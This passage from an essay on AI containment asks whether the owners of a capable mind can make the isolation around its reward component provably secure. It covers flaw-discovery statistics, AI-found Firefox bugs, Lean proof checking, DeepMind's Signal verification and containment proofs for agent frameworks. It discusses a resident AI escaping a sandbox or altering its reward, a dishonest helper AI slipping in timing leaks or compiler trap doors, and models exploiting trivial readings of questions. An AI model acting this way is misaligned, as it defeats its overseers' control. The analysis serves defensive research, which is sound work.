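The assumption that flaws are independent is wrong in several ways. Many flaws are versions of the same mistake, and one change can remove them all. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) describes how researchers had escaped Firefox's sandbox several times by altering *prototypes*, the shared templates from which JavaScript objects take their behaviour. Mozilla froze the prototypes by default instead of repairing each case, and later saw in its logs that AI models had tried this route many times and failed. In the extreme case, where the maintainers fix either all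 the flaws or none and the adversary finds either all or none, the boundary in the middle row would hold with probability 99.5% however many flaws it had.

d and r are also connected, because the flaws that survive are the ones the maintainers find hardest to see. If the mind searches much as they do, it will probably miss most of those flaws too, and r will be low. If its advantage is in discovery, r could be close to 1 for them. Some evidence suggests that today's searchers find some of the same flaws. Clubic's *OpenAI lance GPT-6 Cyber pour traquer les failles et tester leur exploitation*, citing Fortune, reports that 588 of the 948 Linux flaws were previously unknown, which implies that people already knew about the other 360. This overlap makes patching more useful than it would be under Rescorla's assumption that everyone finds flaws at random, but it is little guide to what a far better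 searcher would find.

Finally, an attacker often needs more than one flaw to escape. If two independent layers each hold with probability 61%, the attacker is stopped with probability 85%. But a resident adversary may already be past the first layer. When Mozilla has a model look for sandbox escapes, it lets the model assume that an attacker already controls the sandboxed process.

### Do flaws run out?

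The model treats the flaws as a fixed stock. If the stock is limited and patching uses it up, maintainers who keep going long enough will win. They should see new flaws turn up less and less often. In a standard model that Rescorla describes, the rate of discovery after time t is

N·b·e^(−bt)

where b measures how quickly searchers work. With 100 flaws and b at 0.1 a year, people find flaws at a rate of ten a year to begin with and fewer than four a year a decade later. If the rate stays level instead, the stock is so large that the repairs hardly reduce it.

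Rescorla concluded that his data could not rule out a constant rate. Ozment and Schechter replied in 2006 with *Milk or Wine*, a study of OpenBSD, whose developers had long made security a priority. *Milk or Wine* traced 140 flaws reported over 7.5 years back to the versions that introduced them. Of these, 87 were already in the code when the study period began. There was strong statistical evidence that people reported these old flaws less often over time. The decline was slow, however, and the median old flaw survived for at least 2.6 years.

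Shi and colleagues later extended this work to 22 years of OpenBSD and nine years of Firefox, including 1,630 Firefox flaws. Both programs became more secure with time, but recent developers did not necessarily write safer code than earlier ones. The number of old flaws may therefore fall while new code introduces others.

In all such studies, as Ozment and Schechter acknowledged, a falling rate of reports could mean that fewer flaws remain, that fewer people are looking, or that the people looking cannot find the flaws that remain. Neuhaus and Plattner (2012), in *Software Security Economics*, found that the number of people committing security fixes to Mozilla rose and fell in proportion to the number of fixes, so it is hard to separate the effect of effort from that of the supply of flaws. *Familiarity Breeds Contempt* (2010) warns that treating software as safe because people rarely find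 flaws in it could be a mistake if the standard models are wrong.

Mythos Preview later found a 27-year-old flaw in code that OpenBSD's developers added in 1998, the year Ozment and Schechter's data begin. The flaw went unreported for almost all of the period they studied, while the rate of reports fell, and for another 20 years afterward.

### Firefox in 2026

Firefox is now the best test of whether defenders can finish the job, because several AI models have searched it in turn:

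| Model | Reported | Flaws |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Early 2026 | 22 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | 271, including 180 of high severity |
| GPT-6 Cyber | November 2026 | 81 more, all of high severity |

Mozilla fixed between 20 and 30 security flaws a month in 2025. In April 2026 it fixed 423, with code from more than 100 people. Some of the flaws were 15 or 20 years old.

Mozilla's *The zero-days are numbered* drew from this the optimistic conclusion that software has a limited number of defects and defenders are becoming able to find them all. Attackers used to have the advantage because they could spend months of expensive human effort finding one flaw that the defenders' automatic tools had missed. That advantage disappears if a model can cheaply find everything a person can. Mozilla also said that an elite human researcher could have found any of the flaws. It doesn't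 expect future models to reveal new kinds of flaw that people can't understand, because people designed Firefox in modules so that they could reason about it.

The security expert Bruce Schneier agreed in *Claude Mythos Has Found 271 Zero-Days in Firefox* (2026), assuming defenders can write the patches and get them to users quickly. Carlini and colleagues also expect defenders to benefit more in the long run. They compare AI models to *fuzzers*, tools that feed a program random input until it crashes. People once worried that fuzzers would mainly help attackers, but defenders now rely on them.

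The November result counts against this view, or at least against the idea that the end is near. Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Cyber found 81 Firefox flaws earlier AI testing missed* (2026) quotes Mozilla engineer Brian Grinstead confirming that the model found serious new flaws even after several generations of advanced models had helped to harden the browser. If all 81 were already there in April, Mythos Preview had found 180 of at least 261 serious flaws, or at most 69%. A resident adversary with a 5% chance of finding each of the 81 that Mythos Preview missed would have had a 98% chance of finding at least one.

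That calculation is probably too gloomy. Mozilla counts a flaw as high severity if it causes certain kinds of crash, without checking whether anyone could exploit it, and an attacker usually needs more than one flaw. Some of the 81 may also have been in code written since April, although that would raise a different problem, because developers would be adding serious flaws at a considerable rate. Mozilla plans to scan new code as developers submit it, which should help.

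The defects are finite, as they are in any program of fixed length, but nobody can tell when they have found the last one. After the April search, Mozilla wrote, "We haven't bottomed on all the latent bugs in Firefox". Mozilla also observed that an elite researcher could have found every flaw the search turned up, but that doesn't show what a much more capable searcher would find. Its argument depends on humans being able to understand the code, and Mozilla warns that AI-written code could outgrow that understanding.

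If a far more capable model spent as much effort on Firefox as its predecessors and found nothing, that would be a good sign for the defenders. It would not rule out flaws that only a still more capable model could find, but it would be much better evidence than a year in which the same tools found nothing new.

Browser makers can work towards this over several years, as long as browsers get safer each year. The mind's owners need to finish before the mind starts running, which is realistic only for something small. At the rate OpenAI found in Linux, a reward component of 10,000 lines would have about four flaws. If the maintainers had a 99% chance of catching each flaw, they would have a 96% chance of catching all four. For a kernel with a thousand flaws, the same 99% chance per flaw would give them about a 0.004% chance of catching them all.

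## Can designers use equally capable help to build the boundary?

A model that can find the last few flaws in a 10,000-line component might also be able to prove that none are left. Its owners would depend on work they couldn't have done and might not be able to follow. This dependence matters less for proofs, because a short, simple program can check a proof that only a very capable mind could have found.

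### Checking a proof without trusting the prover

A formal proof is a list of steps. Each step must be a permitted assumption or follow from earlier steps by one of a few fixed rules. For example, one rule allows the step "Q" if "P" and "if P, then Q" both appear above it. The checker compares each step with the rules, which doesn't require understanding why the prover chose that step.

Finding the steps of a proof is harder than checking them. If a proof has 50 steps and the prover has 20 plausible choices at each one, there are 20⁵⁰, or about 10⁶⁵, possible sequences, so the prover has to be good at selecting which to try. The checker only has to check the 50 steps it receives. Greater ability helps a prover find a valid proof sooner, but it doesn't make an invalid step valid.

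*Interactive Proofs as a Unified Framework for Evaluating and Leveraging Verifiable Proof* (2026) names the two roles Merlin and Arthur. Merlin, who may be an AI, does the hard work of constructing a proof, and Arthur does the easier work of checking it. In Lean, a language for writing programs and proofs, the *proof kernel* (unrelated to an operating system's kernel) does Arthur's job. It is a small piece of code that applies the rules. The rest of Lean can help assemble a proof by any method, however unreliable, because the proof kernel checks the result.

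An extreme example came in November 2026. According to Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results*, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic announced that he had proved the Riemann Hypothesis, a famous unsolved problem in mathematics, with Claude's help. The proof was about 17 million lines of Lean, too long for anyone to read. A day later the Lean Focused Research Organisation, the non-profit that develops the Lean language, said it had run the checker and had "full confidence" in the proof.

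A dishonest prover can still try to cheat by leaving a gap, adding an assumption that makes the theorem trivial, or proving an easier statement under the same name. Arthur therefore keeps the statement in a file that Merlin can't change, checks that the submitted proof proves exactly that statement, and has Lean list every assumption the proof relies on. *Trustworthy Numerical Software in the Age of AI* (2026) describes similar precautions in an experiment that gave GPT-6 Sol 60 proof tasks and rejected incomplete proofs, unauthorised assumptions and attempts to bypass the checker.

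The proof file may also come from an attacker. Lean files can contain programs that run while the computer prepares the proof for checking, so opening a hostile file can run hostile code. The owners should prepare the proof on an isolated machine and pass only the finished proof to a proof kernel on another machine.

Designers still have to trust the statement being proved, the definitions it uses, the proof kernel and the computer that runs it. Lean has had bugs, but people have written versions of its proof kernel in several programming languages, and two versions are unlikely to contain the same mistake. That is less reassuring against a prover that deliberately looks for a mistake they share.

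### AlphaProof Code and Signal

The largest test so far of untrusted provers on real software came from Google DeepMind. In *Formal Verification of Signal's Protocol with Gemini*, Kohli and Chaudhuri (November 2026) announced AlphaProof Code, a system of AI agents that prove properties of programs. They used it on libsignal, the library that encrypts messages in the Signal app.

Tom's Hardware's *Google DeepMind AI engineers conjure mathematical proof of Signal's encryption protocol* describes the main steps. The agents first wrote a formal model of how 64-bit Arm instructions, memory and Linux processes work. People and AI models then turned Signal's security goals into specifications. The agents wrote about 1.2 million lines of Lean on the mathematics of the protocol. Another 5.3 million lines showed that the compiled program, which is what a processor actually runs, matched the specifications.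 (The summary attached to DeepMind's announcement gives a lower total, "over three million lines".)

*DeepMind AI formally verifies Signal's encryption code* reports ten theorems. One establishes *forward secrecy*, which means someone who steals today's keys can't use them to read yesterday's messages. Another establishes *post-compromise security*, which means a conversation becomes private again some time after a thief temporarily breaks into a device.

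People reviewed every specification and the roughly 1% of the code that the agents flagged, which would be about 65,000 lines if that means 1% of all 6.5 million. Libnanews' *Signal* puts the specifications and the machine model, which people have to trust, at about 26,000 lines, or one line for every 250 lines of proof. Libnanews is a general news site, so it isn't the best authority for that figure.

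The agents found no new flaws in the code they covered. To check that the system could recognise bad code, the researchers put two old bugs back into a separate copy of the library, and both times the agents proved that the altered version was insecure. A proof that code is insecure is better evidence than a failed attempt to prove it secure, which could just mean that the prover wasn't good enough. But the test was small, and it used only known bugs.

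The work took four weeks. Some other projects give an idea of how the effort has changed:

| Project | Who wrote the proofs | Time |
|---|---|---|
| First seL4 proof | People | 11 person-years |
| CompCert, the verified C compiler | People | Six years |
| A safety checker for the programming language Move | A researcher with Claude | 27 working days |
| CompCert moved to Lean | AI agents working in parallel | Six weeks |
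| Signal's encryption library | AI agents, with people reviewing | Four weeks |

These times are not directly comparable. Four weeks is calendar time on an unknown number of computers, and Xataka's *Verificar el código de Signal era un reto que llevaba años* notes that DeepMind has not disclosed the cost. DeepMind also built on Signal's earlier proofs of smaller parts of its code. Signal reran those proofs whenever a developer changed the code, according to iTnews' *Comms app Signal adds quantum-proof encryption protocol layer*. The agents in *CompCert4Lean* (2026) were moving an existing proof into a new language.

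The Move project offers the best comparison, because Lean FRO (2026) also gives an estimate of five to six months for the same work without AI. By that estimate, the AI-assisted work was four or five times faster. Claude handled routine cases and repaired broken proofs, while the researcher, Ilya Sergey, had to supply the new proof strategies. With the same speedup, the two person-months for a 1,000-line reward component would shrink to about two weeks.

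DeepMind's proof does not cover group chats, the phone apps themselves, key generation, use across several devices, or side channels such as timing. It also assumes that the basic cryptographic components are sound. For a resident adversary, the model of Linux matters most. The theorems apply only if Linux treats the program's memory as the model describes, and an attacker who gains root could read the keys even if every instruction in libsignal works correctly.

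AlphaProof Code therefore makes it look more feasible for AI to prove an isolation boundary, though it hasn't shown that AI can. An obvious next target is the integrity and confidentiality theorems that seL4 still lacks on x86. The multi-core version may be harder, because faster proof-writing helps little until someone has worked out what to prove. According to *How Could Formal Verification Help with Cyber Resilience?*, researchers don't yet have good ways even to reason about which properties to verify when several processes run at once.

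### Proving a boundary around an AI agent

Moon and Varshney (2026), in *Containment Verification*, used AI to prove something closer to an isolation boundary. An *agentic framework* is the software that turns an AI model's output into actions such as opening a file. Moon and Varshney gave PocketFlow, a very small framework, a policy that lets the model read files in only one folder, use only approved tools, and take only a limited number of steps.

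The proof treats the model as a procedure with no code inside, which might return any action, so the model's intelligence doesn't appear in the theorem. Dafny, a language with a built-in proof tool, has to confirm that the framework obeys the policy for every action the procedure could return. The method is refinement, as with seL4.

Moon and Varshney had Claude models write the specifications as well as the proofs. A model that does both can read the code and write a specification that merely describes it, such as "the framework opens the files that it opens", which every program satisfies. To prevent this, the step that writes the safety property gets a template and a description of the interface, but never the code. A later step has access to the code but can't weaken the property.

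The files then go through three automatic tests. Dafny must accept them as well formed within 30 seconds. A version of the proof with most of its content removed must fail, because a specification it could satisfy would require almost nothing. A version with a plausible planted mistake must also fail.

Moon and Varshney tried the system on two small applications, with and without the barrier between the safety property and the code. All four runs passed every test, and Dafny took 1.2 to 2.5 seconds to verify each path through an application.

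One of the four proofs guaranteed less than it seemed to. The template for the second application had no field for that application's sensitive actions. Without the barrier, the model detected the mismatch and left the nearest field empty. The policy required everything recorded in that field to be permitted, and the empty field met this requirement because it contained nothing to check. None of the three tests caught this. With the barrier, the model used the template's fields as stand-ins, so the policy had something to restrict. Moon and Varshney propose a further test to confirm that such fields can be filled.

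Their guarantee also covers only actions that go through the framework. It doesn't cover flaws in Python, the kernel or the hardware, so they recommend putting a sandbox underneath. PocketFlow's interface had just four kinds of action, and an interface that let the model run any command would make the guarantee nearly worthless. Limiting the interface to a few actions would hardly matter for the reward component, where the mind only needs to submit a record.

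### Does the specification say what people meant?

Even when proofs are easy to produce, people still have to decide what to prove. DeepMind's researchers wrote that most of their effort went into specifications, and that "once proofs become cheap, the hard question is what to prove". Chaudhuri told Wired that he doesn't want AI to write both the goals and the proofs, which he compared to AI taking an exam it wrote for itself.

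An AI that can choose how to interpret a question may choose a reading that makes the answer trivial. The Decoder's *Deepmind's research AI occasionally solves what humans can't* describes 200 of one system's answers to mathematical questions. Of these, 63 were mathematically correct, but only 13 answered the intended question. The other 50 relied on trivial readings. A fixed formal statement of each question would have prevented this, but someone would have had to write it correctly.

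People also tend to assume that "verified" software has stronger guarantees than its proofs support. Symbolic Software (2026), a critic of how some companies promote verified cryptography, reports that the library libcrux silently produced wrong outputs on certain platforms in late 2025. Cryspen, which makes libcrux, acknowledges in *The strengths and limits of formal verification* that not all of the code has proofs yet. The post *Interactive theorem proving is not adversarially robust* argues that formal code can be sloppy too, and that this is a serious problem for plans to use formal proof to keep a superintelligence's reasoning sound.

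Cade Metz of the New York Times points out that designers can't anticipate everything that will go wrong once people use an application. This is less of a problem for isolation than for most software, because designers can write that the mind must not change certain cells of memory without anticipating everything that could go wrong. The greater danger is in the definitions behind that sentence. If the definition of "the component's memory" leaves out one page, the theorem will be true, but the reward function may still change.

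The owners could look for such gaps by asking a second AI to write a program that satisfies the specification but still lets the mind change a score. Anyone could check a successful answer by running it. An unsuccessful search would be weak evidence that no gaps exist, especially if the second AI preferred not to succeed.

### A helper that can't be trusted

A dishonest helper can't get a false theorem past a sound proof kernel, but it can often choose which correct program to supply. Suppose the specification requires the owners' machine to accept a score only if its tag is right. One program compares all 39 digits of the tag before returning a result. Another stops at the first wrong digit. Both satisfy the specification, but the second takes slightly longer for each correct leading digit. Someone who can submit forged scores and measure the delay could find the right tag one digit at a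 time, in at most 390 attempts.

The helper could supply the second program along with a valid proof. The owners can add timing to the specification, but they can rule out only the leaks they know about, and a helper that understands the hardware better than they do might know others. The risk is greatest if the helper is another copy of the mind, since both might recognise the same gap without communicating.

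The helper could also corrupt the tools, as Ken Thompson did with a Unix trap door he explained in his 1984 lecture *Reflections on Trusting Trust*. He changed the C compiler to add a secret password whenever it compiled the Unix login program. Anyone who read the compiler's source would have seen this change, so he also made the compiler recognise its own source and add both changes again. He compiled this version once and then deleted the changes from the source. From then on, the clean source produced a corrupt compiler every time. Thompson concluded that "you can't trust code that you did not totally create yourself."

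David A. Wheeler's reply, set out fully in a 2009 dissertation, is *diverse double-compiling*. The owners use a second compiler, made by someone else, to translate the suspect compiler's source code. The resulting program contains different machine code from the suspect compiler but should behave as the source code specifies. They then use this program to translate the same source again. If the suspect compiler has not been tampered with and always gives the same output for the same input, the final result will match it bit for bit. If it contains Thompson's trick, the two will differ. Wheeler used the method on the widely used compiler GCC and on a small compiler that already contained a trap door.

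The second compiler may be slow and may have trap doors, as long as this particular source code doesn't trigger them. But the method shows only that a compiler matches its source, so people still have to read the source. It would also fail if the helper had written both compilers. Copies of a compiler or a proof kernel that date from before the helper existed would be a good choice, if the helper never had a chance to alter them.

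A proof about the compiled program avoids part of the problem, because a password added by the compiler would be in the code that the proof covers. But the proof checker is also a compiled program, so the owners need at least one small tool that they trust for some other reason.

### Does capable AI favour the defender?

In *My response to AI 2027*, a July 2025 essay about a scenario in which a superintelligent AI defeats humanity within a few years, Buterin expected computer security to strongly favour defenders in the long run. He noted that carefully written software already had fewer bugs per thousand lines than it used to, and that sandboxes and small trusted components were spreading. He accepted that a superintelligent bug finder would be very dangerous for a while if only attackers had one. But he argued that if everyone can use AI that finds bugs and writes proofs, developers will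 run it before each release, leaving no bugs for attackers to find.

He allowed two exceptions. Some flaws come from the difficulty of stating what people want, and developers of unimportant software will probably use AI to write more code instead of safer code. He thought neither applied to questions like whether an attacker can take over a machine that people's lives depend on. Buterin (2026) has since described programmers at Ethereum and elsewhere who write code in very low-level languages and prove it correct in Lean.

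The two sides may not have equally good AI at the same time. Developers can search for flaws only with models that already exist, while a resident adversary may be a newer model that finds what they missed, as GPT-6 Cyber did in Firefox. This problem would be severe for the mind's owners. If their helper is less capable than the mind, it may miss flaws that the mind will find. If it is equally capable, they have as much reason to distrust it as to distrust the mind.

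This reply is strong when the helper searches for flaws but much weaker when it writes a proof. A helper that writes a proof doesn't have to anticipate the mind's attacks, because the theorem covers them all. It only has to be capable enough to find the proof, and people managed that for seL4 in 2009 without AI. The helper doesn't have to be honest for the theorem to be true, either, so a weaker model, or a stronger one that nobody trusts, could write the proof. Buterin's argument is therefore most convincing for a small component that the owners build from scratch, and least convincing for Linux, where they would mostly have to rely on searching for flaws.

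With equally capable help for the designers, whether the mind still outmatches them depends on where it attacks. The owners can pay for more computing speed and let a helper work on 1,000 lines for a year before they switch the mind on. The mind's skill at finding bugs doesn't help it against code that has been proved correct. Its advantage in knowledge is harder to remove. A helper might know physics that the owners don't, and might tell them about a new effect like Rowhammer, which they could test in a laboratory. But if it says that no such effects remain, a proof kernel can't check that claim.
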